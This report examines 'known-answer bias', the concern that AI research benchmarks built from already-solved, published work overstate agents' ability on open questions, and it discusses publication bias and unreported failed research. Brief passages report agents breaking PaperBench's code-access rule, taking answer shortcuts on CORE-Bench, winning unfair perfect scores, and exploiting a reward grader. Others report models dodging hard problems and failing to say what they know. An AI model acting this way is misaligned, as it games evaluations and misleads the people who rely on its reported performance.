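# Known-answer bias in AI research benchmarks built from published successes

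## How research benchmarks are built from finished work

Known-answer bias is the error of treating an AI system's score on research problems that people have already solved as an estimate of how well it would do on unsolved ones. The name is not an established term. Researchers who discuss the same worry mostly write about "verifiable tasks", whose results a program can score against a fixed measure, or about grading against an "anchor", such as a published result.

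The systems at issue are agents, AI models that work through many steps with tools. They write code, run experiments, read the output and choose what to try next. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a scaffold, the software that feeds the model its earlier results and steers its search. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 39 tasks under one scaffold and 51% of the same tasks under another.

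A research benchmark is a fixed set of research tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare agents. They also use the scores to promote their agents and to make decisions about safety. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) proposed *PaperBench* as a measure of autonomy for the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to monitor dangerous capabilities.

Most of these benchmarks start from finished work, partly because it proves the task is possible. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) admit a task only after an expert in the field has written a private workflow that reproduces the paper's result and has run it from start to finish within the agent's resource limits. Such a workflow is a reference solution, meaning finished human work that shows the task is feasible and that graders score submissions against.

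Finished work also supplies a number to compare with. An accuracy of 93% on a text-classification dataset is hard to judge without knowing that the best published method reached 90.5%. Finished work makes grading easier too, because a short program can compare a submission with the known answer. Where no program can do that, designers use the finished paper to write a rubric, a list of narrow requirements that a grader checks one at a time.

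In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) say they wanted realistically difficult tasks but also needed the benchmark to be much easier to build than to solve. Checking whether a single paper reproduces can take hours, so they drew on papers whose code other people had already made runnable.

### Replication

In a replication task, the agent must reproduce a published result. PaperBench contains 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives each paper and an addendum in which the original authors clear up ambiguities. Starace and colleagues withhold the rubric and the original code, and they bar the agent from web pages that host that code. They caught 10 violations in 646 runs and scored those runs zero. The agent must write all its code from scratch, including one script that runs all the experiments. The graders then copy its work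 to a clean machine, run the script and apply the rubric.

The rubric is a tree. Its root stands for replication of the whole paper, and each branch splits into narrower requirements, ending in leaves that an expert could each check in under fifteen minutes. Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and every parent's score is the weighted average of its children's. The final score is R = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the score of leaf i and wᵢ is the product of the weight shares on the path down to it. Suppose the root has two branches with weights 3 and 1, and the heavier branch has two equally weighted leaves. An agent that passes one of those leaves and nothing else scores 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%.

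The 20 papers together have 8,316 leaves. Only 566 of them, about 7%, check whether a result matches the paper's; the others reward correct code or running the right experiment. The leaves have different weights, so 7% is not the share of the score, but an agent can clearly earn a good deal of credit without reproducing a finding. A language model marks each attempt for about $66, while a human expert would need tens of hours. On attempts that humans had also marked, the model's F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.83.

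The best agent in April 2025 averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work. These scores are now out of date.

The newest replication results come from PaperBenchX, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026. Its 93 tasks cover electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent receives the paper, a statement of what to reproduce, and the specialist simulation software that the field uses. It can see the values the paper reports, but not the tolerances, the rubric or the expert's files. The graders delete the agent's outputs, rerun its workflow and score only what the rerun produces. They count a task as fully reproduced when the agent earns more than 90% of the marks.

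OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first of ten agents, averaging 59.1% and fully reproducing 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent managed a full reproduction. Agents fell short mostly in the last stage. The average agent earned about 62% of the marks for building and running the model, but 43% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. The 59% does not show progress from the earlier 21%, because the fields differ.

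*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 machine learning papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The target for each paper is the cheapest experiment that still establishes the main claim, together with its reported value. The best agent reproduced 41% of the targets when the authors had released code, data and trained models, and 27% when it had to train the model itself. When the authors had released no code, the best rate was 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates understate what the strongest agents can do.

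CORE-Bench is a narrower benchmark built from 90 papers on CodeOcean, a site where researchers deposit code and data in runnable bundles. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent receives the code, the data and a short readme file. It must install the software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as the test accuracy of a model. The designers reproduced each paper three times by hand. An answer is correct if it falls within the range predicted from those runs, and the agent must answer every question correctly to pass the task.

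The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in September 2024. By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had corrected 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left from an earlier run. On the repaired benchmark, the top agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one.

Agents score 100% on CORE-Bench and 41% on the easiest tier of RECLAIM, although both supply working materials. Weaker agents explain part of the gap, and selection probably explains another part. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, needed a fairly simple command and gave stable results. They "did not see a need to include irreproducible papers" because they were testing whether an agent can run code, not whether the paper is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as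 a clear selection bias toward projects that already reproduce.

### Competition

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, built their tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. They began with 5,673 completed contests and kept 75, excluding, among others, those whose grading they could not recreate. The agent gets the contest description and the data, and has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. It can use a tool to check the file's format, but the tool returns no score. The agent cannot see the test answers, and the rules forbid looking up other people's solutions.

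The benchmark ranks the agent on the original contest's leaderboard, as if it had entered at the time. In a contest with a thousand or more teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%. The comparison favours the agent somewhat, since it can often use newer methods than the human competitors had.

In October 2024 the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of the contests, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each. The agent in *EurekAgent* (2026) won medals in six of seven contests with a single run each. Its developers picked those seven from the low-complexity part of the benchmark to include easy, medium and hard contests, so the result shows great progress but isn't an estimate of the medal rate across all 75.

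### Beating the published method

The third construction gives the agent more room to invent. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from 2025 conferences and removed the central method from each paper's code. The agent receives the datasets, the older methods used for comparison in the paper, their scores, and a grading script it can run at any time. Its task is to devise a method that outperforms the older ones.

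Contamination occurs when a task's solution appears in a model's training data or on the web it can search. To limit this, the researchers chose recent papers, blocked 160 web addresses and excluded search results from after October 2024. They also put the missing method back into each package and confirmed that it still reached roughly the published score. They call such known solutions "calibration points", with the older methods marking the floor and the published method marking a soft ceiling.

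An agent running on GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in 1 of 15 runs. In that run, on a paper about a method for explaining time-series predictions, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the published method. On the paper's other main measure, the agent's best score of 0.525 was below even the older method's 0.573.

AIRS-Bench gives away less. Lupidi and colleagues took 20 tasks from 17 papers, and each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure. The agent receives these along with the scoring script. It does not receive the published method, the published score or any starting code. To average over tasks with different measures, they first convert each raw score s into φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s*|, where s* is the best score possible in principle. On this scale the step from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as the step from 0.9 to 0.99. They then compute

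(φ(s) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published) − φ(worst)),

so that the worst run on a task gets 0 and the published result gets 1. Take the text-classification task, where the published accuracy was 90.5% and an agent reached 93.1%. If the worst run had scored 50%, the agent's normalised score would be about 1.19. The formula needs a published result in the denominator, so it cannot place an agent on a problem that nobody has solved.

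In February 2026, agents beat the published result on 4 of the 20 tasks in at least one run. How impressive this is depends on the published result, which reflects how much effort people have put into a dataset as well as how hard the problem is. In the text-classification case, the published method was a single language model with ordinary fine-tuning, and the agent beat it by training two such models and combining their outputs.

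Later agents do better. The agent in *AIRA_2* (March 2026) beat the published score in every run on at least three tasks, two of which were not among the earlier four. On one of the three, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, at least one run got a perfect score, and the paper warns that perfect scores usually come from unfair solutions.

### From solved tasks to unsolved ones

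The designers of these benchmarks make two claims about what a score means. Siegel and colleagues hold that reproducing research is easier than doing new research and a necessary step toward it. If so, an agent that fails at reproduction is not ready for original work. Starace and colleagues go further and suggest that a model that scores highly on their benchmark would also have some ability to do open-ended machine learning research. This second claim matters more each year because the first applies only to agents that fail. It no longer applies to agents that solve every task in CORE-Bench, at least for rerunning other people's code.

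Success on known-answer tasks is used to infer ability on open questions. A known-answer task is one whose designers already have a solution or result when they set it, while an open question is one that nobody had answered when it was posed. All seven benchmarks above consist of known-answer tasks, including the two that leave the agent free to invent, because a published method had already reached the score to beat in both. *NatureBench* (2026) surveys the benchmarks that start from papers and describes their targets as reading, reviewing, reproducing or "rediscovery of known findings".

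A researcher with an open question has no assurance that an answer exists, no score to aim for and often no easy way to tell a good result from a bad one. An agent that does well with these aids may do much worse without them, in which case its benchmark score overstates its ability to do open research. The score could also understate that ability, because replication requires agreement with choices somebody else made, often down to the settings of a simulation. An agent that fails to match another group's antenna measurements might still find something useful when it doesn't have to match them. How well a score on solved tasks predicts performance on open questions therefore depends on what the known answer contributes to the score and how agents perform without it.

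## What a known answer tells the solver

A task built from finished work can give the solver five pieces of information: that an answer exists, that the solver can reach it with the data, tools and time supplied, that the question is worth asking, which direction to take, and what counts as success. Researchers with an open question have to establish or guess each of these themselves. Benchmarks differ in how many they supply, and the more an agent receives, the weaker its score is as evidence of how well it would do on open questions.

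### The five pieces of information

Knowing that a problem has an answer helps a great deal, even without any other information. In his chapter *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the scientist to a codebreaker. The most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message isn't gibberish, which is why people mix meaningless strings in with real messages to waste the codebreaker's time. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". On this view, the only secret about the atomic bomb that anyone could have kept was that it could be built.

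The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but a small calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a solver tries one approach after another, and each has a 10% chance of working if the problem has an answer at all. Let p be the solver's initial confidence that it has one. After n failures, that confidence should fall to

p(0.9)ⁿ / (p(0.9)ⁿ + 1 − p).

A solver might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an answer exists, and that each attempt would have a 10% chance of finding it if it does. The solver should then put the chance that an answer exists at 26% after ten failures and 11% after twenty. The next attempt has about a 1% chance of working, and giving up is probably sensible. If the solver knows that an answer exists, that chance stays at 100% however many attempts fail, so the twenty-first attempt looks as promising as the first.

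People can also tell a solver that an answer exists when nobody knows whether one does. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a claim from the 1970s about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* instructs the model to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists, and not to answer that the conjecture is open. This also directed the model to look for a proof rather than a counterexample. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, many mathematicians have found that language models try to avoid such problems by pointing to failed human attempts. The prompt also required at least eight hours of work and allowed up to 64 agents at once, so we can't tell from the proof how much the assumption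 contributed.

A problem can have an answer that the solver is unable to find. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each task almost certainly has an answer, because either the conjecture or its negation is provable unless Lean's axioms cannot settle it. But nobody knows whether a system can find any of the proofs within the limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

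PaperBench, the replication benchmark, gives agents much more assurance that its tasks are feasible. Starace and colleagues dropped papers that needed several machines at once, relied on closed commercial models, required people to label new data, or gave too little detail for anyone to replicate them. An agent working on one of the remaining papers can assume that a single machine will be enough.

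In nearly every benchmark, somebody else has already decided that the question is worth asking, so that decision is easy to overlook. Conference reviewers had rated PaperBench's papers among the best of their year, and sponsors put up about $1.9 million in prizes for the 75 contests in MLE-bench. By contrast, some AI systems choose their own question and write a paper about it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, point out that a weak paper from such a system may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. To remove this ambiguity, they asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction, and the scientist's criteria for a good follow-up.

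The direction is the information closest to the answer itself. The agent in PaperBench reads a description of the method it has to build, while ResearchGym removes the method, and a person checked that no hint of it remained. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured how much partial disclosure helps. They put a worked solution into the model's prompt and hid varying random shares of its words. On a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations scored close to zero without help. With half of the words visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%.

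The exchange rate will not carry over to research, since the experiment used small models and simple problems. It also had no condition in which the existence of an answer was in doubt, because every problem came with an answer key, even when every word was hidden from the models.

A known answer also gives the solver a test of success. A Kaggle contest has a clean dataset and a stated measure, but Chan and colleagues concede that real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement, so researchers must also choose the data and the measure.

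The table compares five benchmarks on these points, going by their designers' own descriptions.

| Benchmark | Does an answer exist? | Can the agent reach it? | Is it worth asking? | Is the direction given? | Is success defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Yes, in print | Yes, on one machine | Yes | Yes, the paper describes the method | Yes, by the paper's results, though the rubric stays hidden |
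| ResearchGym | Yes, in print | Yes, the published method runs in the same package | Yes | No | Yes, by scores to beat and a grading script |
| MLE-bench | Yes, human entries | Partly: people often had weeks or months, the agent has 24 hours | Yes | No | Yes, by the contest's measure |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Almost certainly, as a proof or a disproof | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes, by a proof that Lean accepts |
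| Into the Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though scientists advised on computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes, by conditions stated in full |

Some of these entries are generous. In ResearchGym, "reachable" means that the published method runs within the limits, though its inventors presumably needed more than 24 hours to think of it. In Into the Unknown, whether an answer exists depends on the type of question. About half of its directions are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and these have an answer whatever the experiments show. Others ask for a method that beats an existing one, and there may be no such method.

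In all five benchmarks, including the two built on unsolved problems, the question has already been judged worth asking and success has been defined, so none of them can measure how well an agent chooses a question. The existence column matters most for interpreting failure. When an agent fails on PaperBench, the fault lies with the agent or the grading, because the result is known to exist. None of the 135 submissions to Into the Unknown met every condition, but that alone does not show whether the agents fell short or some conditions were impossible to meet.

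### Who knows the answer

An answer may be known to the public, to the designers alone, or to neither. The winning methods for many Kaggle contests are on the web. First Proof, a mathematics challenge, uses problems that its contributors had solved in their own research without publishing the proofs. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. A model cannot have memorised the proofs, but the contributors know that each problem has a short one.

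The public record can also contain an answer that the person setting the problem has missed. In 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, replied in a public post quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". By this report's definition the ten problems were never open, although everyone involved thought they were.

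Designers take steps to keep the answer from the agent. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's code with the 50 top public notebooks for the contest and disqualify anything more than 60% similar. Such measures hide the answer itself, but an agent may still be able to infer from the form of the task that somebody had an answer when the task entered the benchmark. In ResearchGym, for example, Garikaparthi and colleagues supply a results table with the older methods filled in and blanks for the agent's own, which is a fairly clear hint that better results belong there.

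An agent benefits even if it doesn't infer that an answer exists. The designers have already removed the tasks without solutions, so persistence always has a chance of success. An agent's belief that an answer exists is separate from whether one does. OpenAI's prompt led its model to believe that an answer existed when nobody knew whether one did. A benchmark with perfectly disguised tasks would give the agent no sign that answers exist, but the scores would still come only from tasks that somebody had solved.

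### Contamination, grading and difficulty

A benchmark can be free of contamination and still have known-answer bias. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions so that a model would not recognise them. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised contests and 8.5% of the originals. They also estimated how familiar the model was with each contest's web pages and found no link with its score. The result covers one model from 2024, and they don't claim that it extends to later ones. Even if it held for every model, the disguised contests would still have clean data, a sensible measure and a history of people doing well on them.

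Whether a question has a known answer doesn't determine how easy it is to grade. A program can score answers to some open questions in minutes, and some known answers take experts days to check.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer known** | MLE-bench: predict how fast mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. A program scores the predictions. | PaperBench: replicate a machine learning paper. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. |
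| **Answer unknown** | FrontierMath Erdős: find how many colours the plane needs if no two points one unit apart may share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and Lean checks the proof. | Into the Unknown: find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The judge checks the paper, code and logs against a rubric made with the scientist. |

Warnings about verifiable tasks apply to the left-hand column, and known-answer bias applies to the top row. The two are easy to confuse because so many benchmarks are in the top left cell, where both apply.

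An open problem also becomes a known-answer problem when somebody solves it. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a set called FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which each solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of them, and that three other models then also solved it at least some of the time. Their solutions are just as valid, but by then Epoch AI knew that the problem had a solution.

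The third source of confusion is difficulty, which is separate from whether an answer is known. Known-answer tasks can be very hard, and replicating one PaperBench paper takes an expert at least several days. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of familiar techniques. A question may be open only because nobody has looked very hard for an answer. A benchmark of open questions is therefore not automatically more demanding than one built from published papers, and choosing harder papers would not remove known-answer bias.

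### Hard cases

A chess puzzle captioned "White wins" is a known-answer task because the caption tells the solver that a win exists. When the same position comes up in a game, the player has to suspect that there is a win, decide how many minutes to spend looking for it, and be ready to make an ordinary move if nothing turns up. Someone who solves 90% of puzzles might find far fewer of the same wins in games.

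A definition of known-answer bias based on who knows the answer is hard to apply to a position reached in a game. The position may well be in a puzzle book that neither player has read, in which case somebody knows the answer. The difference is that the puzzle's composer chose the position because it contains a win, whereas the players reached it for other reasons. An answer that someone knows produces known-answer bias only if it influenced which tasks the solver was given.

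George Dantzig's homework raises the opposite difficulty. Dantzig, who later invented the simplex method, told the story in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986). As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he arrived late to a class taught by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in 1939 according to Heinz Klaus Strick. Two famous unsolved problems in statistics were on the blackboard. Dantzig copied them down thinking they were homework, solved both, and apologised a few days later for taking so long.

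Neither Neyman nor anyone else had answers to these questions, so Dantzig's success is evidence of ability on open questions, and there is no bias to correct. But Dantzig thought they were homework, and therefore believed that a solution existed and that a student on the course could find it.

People usually tell the story of Dantzig mistaking unsolved problems for homework to show that he solved them because of the mistake. Albers and Reid's interview gives only weak support for that. The claim that Dantzig would otherwise have become discouraged and never solved the problems is the moral of a minister's sermon, which Dantzig was summarising. Dantzig himself said only that the problems "seemed to be a little harder to do than usual". Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald had a paper ready for print with the same main result as Dantzig's second solution, so at least one person solved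 that problem without mistaking it for homework. We also don't hear about students who made Dantzig's mistake and failed to solve the problem.

A speed record can be used to set either a known-answer task or an open question. If the fastest known program completes a computation in 100 seconds, matching that time is a known-answer task because the record holder has done it. Beating it is an open question, since a faster program may not exist and nobody knows how much faster it could be. If the record has fallen ten times in the past year, another improvement is likely but not certain.

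When a benchmark's goal is to beat a published score, its designers know that the published score is achievable, but they know no more than the agent about whether a higher one is. In ResearchGym, an agent that outscores the older methods but not the published one has done something the designers knew was possible. The agent's one successful run beat the published score, but only on one of the paper's two main measures.

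### Researchers' own estimates of solvability

Before giving months to a problem, good researchers ask whether it looks solvable with the methods and equipment they have, and they pass over many that don't. One could argue that a benchmark with guaranteed answers gives the solver only what a competent researcher would have worked out anyway, so the bias must be small. Into the Unknown made this kind of estimate when it proposed directions thought to merit publication if done well.

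This is a fair description of how research starts, but an estimate that an answer exists should fall with each failed attempt, while a guarantee stays fixed. If the researcher in the earlier calculation starts out 90% confident, that confidence should drop to about 52% after twenty failures, and the researcher has a real decision to make about whether to go on. A solver with a guarantee would still be 100% confident. Good judgement at the outset narrows this gap, but every failure widens it.

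Experts also get these estimates wrong in both directions. FrontierMath: Open Problems includes problems that have no solution of the required form, which its designers estimate at 10% to 40% of the set, because they cannot tell which ones those are. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which helps keep it unsolved. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

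*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes research suggesting that language models often represent internally that a mathematical problem is unsolvable but fail to say so in their answers. Recognising that a problem is unsolvable is therefore a separate ability from acting on that recognition, and a benchmark made up entirely of solvable tasks gives no credit for either.

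## Failed and abandoned research that never becomes a task

A benchmark built from finished, published work leaves out ideas that failed, ideas that researchers dropped before testing them properly, and questions that nobody could state precisely enough to test. A failed idea at least produces a result, so statisticians can sometimes estimate how many such results are missing. An idea dropped before a clear test might have worked, but often only the people who dropped it know about it. A question that nobody could make precise may never lead to an experiment. Almost all existing figures concern failed ideas, so they understate how much research is missing.

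### Studies that never reach a journal

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its usual name in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979). He pointed out that nobody can tell how many studies researchers in a field have run but never reported. Under the usual statistical threshold, about one test in twenty looks significant even when there is no effect. Rosenthal described an extreme case, which he did not offer as an estimate, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers.

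Registered Reports, a newer publishing format, make it easier to judge how many negative results go unpublished. A journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

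If the true success rate is 44% and researchers publish every success, then out of 100 studies, 44 succeed and 56 fail. For successes to make up 96% of published papers, only about 2 of the 56 failures can have been published.

That calculation attributes the whole gap to unpublished studies, but authors can also turn a null result into a positive one by trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, even though they could make only analytic choices that an epidemiologist could defend. A benchmark task built from a paper produced this way may have a wrong "known answer".

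Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would make 44% too low as a general success rate. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible explanation for the gap. Two other comparisons in psychology, summarised in *Preregistration in practice*, found smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. They included studies that had been preregistered without any promise of publication. All three comparisons found a gap in the same direction, but its size varied considerably.

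Much failed research is lost before anyone submits it to a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Drug trials show a similar pattern. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites figures showing that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

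### Missing failures in machine learning

In machine learning, a negative result usually means that a new method failed to beat existing ones. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, say that researchers may quickly abandon such a method because they are unlikely to get it published. In psychology, a result is negative if the data do not support the study's hypothesis, so percentages of negative results from the two fields aren't directly comparable.

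The closest evidence comes from one subfield, which uses machine learning to solve the equations describing fluids faster than standard numerical methods do. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers from this subfield. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, 4 reported doing worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

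A high success rate could just mean that the methods work, so McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a popular technique that experts agree is slower than standard methods for these problems. Only 7 of the 60 gave the speed comparison anywhere in the text, and 5 gave it in the abstract. Among the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. Some authors in the slower group may have left speed out because they valued the technique for other reasons, but it's hard to explain such a large difference that way.

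The successes were also weaker than they looked. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 papers had compared their method with a poor version of the standard one, for example by running it at needlessly high accuracy. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which beat the machine learning method in seven. Benchmarks like ResearchGym take both the older scores and the target score from a published paper, so if that paper used weak competitors, the agent gets an easy score to beat. McGreivy and Hakim covered only fluid equations and papers up to April 2023, so the rates may differ elsewhere in machine learning.

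Some conferences have started to welcome negative results. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made reproducibility an official track, and its organisers wrote in *MLRC 2026* that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. But a failure to reproduce a result still starts from a published claim, and Karl and colleagues think journals and conferences accept such failures more readily than failures of new methods. The new track therefore does little to document ideas that never worked and were never published.

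### Dead ends behind a published result

Successful projects have failures too, but the published papers usually leave them out. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, follow a 1963 essay by the biologist Peter Medawar in saying that researchers write a paper to present a result rather than the path that led to it. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) suggests that authors with a positive result may leave out their negative ones for fear of making the work look less valuable.

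Li and Chen reconstructed eight projects from what the researchers involved had written or could confirm. One team wanted a program to learn to describe tables from only a few hundred examples. In early results, the program easily learned to copy facts from the table but not to write fluent sentences. The team then went back to a paper it had started from, whose method switched between writing new words and copying existing ones. It kept the copying part and replaced the writing part with a language model already trained on other text.

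An agent that replicates the finished paper receives this design in its instructions. It doesn't have to notice that the earlier version fell short, work out which half was at fault, or decide whether to repair the idea or drop it.

A benchmark designer cannot easily restore these steps. Li and Chen point out that papers rarely give the order of events and that only the researchers know the reasons for each step. People also have limited access to their own past reasoning. Code versions and experiment logs can settle the order, but there is no way to verify the stated reasons afterwards. To avoid these problems, somebody has to record the project as it happens.

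### Failures inside AI developers

Companies publish even less about their failures, and the exceptions are informative. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company includes a short section on unsuccessful attempts, which covers two ideas:

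- **Grading each step.** A second model would reward good intermediate steps as well as correct final answers. The developers found it hard to define a step and hard to tell whether one was correct. The model in training also learns to exploit the grader.
- **Tree search.** The model would explore many branches of an answer, as the Go program AlphaGo explores moves. The number of possible texts was far larger than the number of possible moves, and the developers struggled to train a model that could judge unfinished answers.

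DeepSeek adds that its failures do not rule out either approach. "Failure" here means roughly that an idea was not worth the resources it took in this project. The two examples, which the developers chose, also do not show how many ideas they tried.

DeepSeek's developers first tried their main idea, reinforcement learning, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on a mathematics competition. It worked when they moved to models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. A team that couldn't afford larger models would probably have recorded the approach as a failure.

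Marin, a Stanford project, publishes its research as it happens. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process along with the finished model. The Marin team's retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model includes failed fixes that a normal account would leave out. During training, the model's prediction error kept jumping. The team tried three ways of limiting or skipping unusually large updates to the model, but none stopped the jumps, which became unmanageable after 80,000 steps. The team then rebuilt the stored state of its optimiser, the algorithm that calculates each update. The jumps stopped for a few thousand steps, then returned. A different optimiser, Muon, also failed. Finally the team changed the model's attention layers, and the jumps stopped.

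Another failure came near the end, when the team found questions from a mathematics test in its training data and a fault in how it shuffled the data. It then repeated the last phase. By its own token counts (a token is a short piece of text), the discarded phase and the brief restarts used about 1.1 trillion of 7.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 15% of the training. That figure measures training lost to failures within a project that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often projects fail.

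Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also list smaller experiments, sixteen of which have a written conclusion. In five of these, the team found no major gain or decided the idea wasn't worth adopting. Three of the five tested whether adding a particular source of text late in training helped, and each ended with "No major improvement compared to control." These counts don't give a failure rate, because the team selects the list by hand and includes only experiments with at least one run or report.

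The projects provide examples of all three kinds of missing work, and each would need something different before a designer could use it.

| Missing work | Example | What a designer would need |
|---|---|---|
| An idea that failed | Marin's extra text from Wikipedia gave no major improvement | Enough repeated runs to show that there is no improvement to find |
| An idea dropped before a clear test | Marin abandoned Muon, and the team wrote that it probably needed more time to tune it | Somebody to finish the test |
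| A question nobody made precise | DeepSeek could not settle what counts as a correct step of reasoning | An agreed definition of a step and of a correct one |

### How much frontier research fails

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5, accounted for about a tenth of that. The total is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was spread over two years, and so counted $2 billion for research.

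In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI. For two Chinese companies that had just published their accounts, they estimate 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because such companies can learn from the leaders which ideas work, or simply that something is possible. Wiener saw the same advantage in knowing that a problem has an answer. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

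The other 90% of OpenAI's spending includes basic research, synthetic training data, and successful experiments that led to the final run, so it is not a failure rate. The final run can include failed work, as it did at Marin. The estimate is also getting old, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

There seems to be no good estimate of the share of research directions that frontier AI developers abandon. In medicine, people can count drug candidates when they enter clinical trials and again when regulators approve them, and Lee cites a failure rate of over 90%. AI developers have no public register of the directions they start. It's also unclear what would count as one direction, since it may involve a single afternoon's run or a year of work by a whole team, and a team may change an idea so much that nobody can say whether it abandoned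 the original.

### Whether failures are worth including

One reasonable argument for leaving failures out is that a method may fail because of a bug, poor tuning or too small a model, in which case the failure is weak evidence against the idea. Karl and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that positive results have the same weakness, since a small improvement may come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of dataset. They think the remedy for both is careful experiments and good reviewing.

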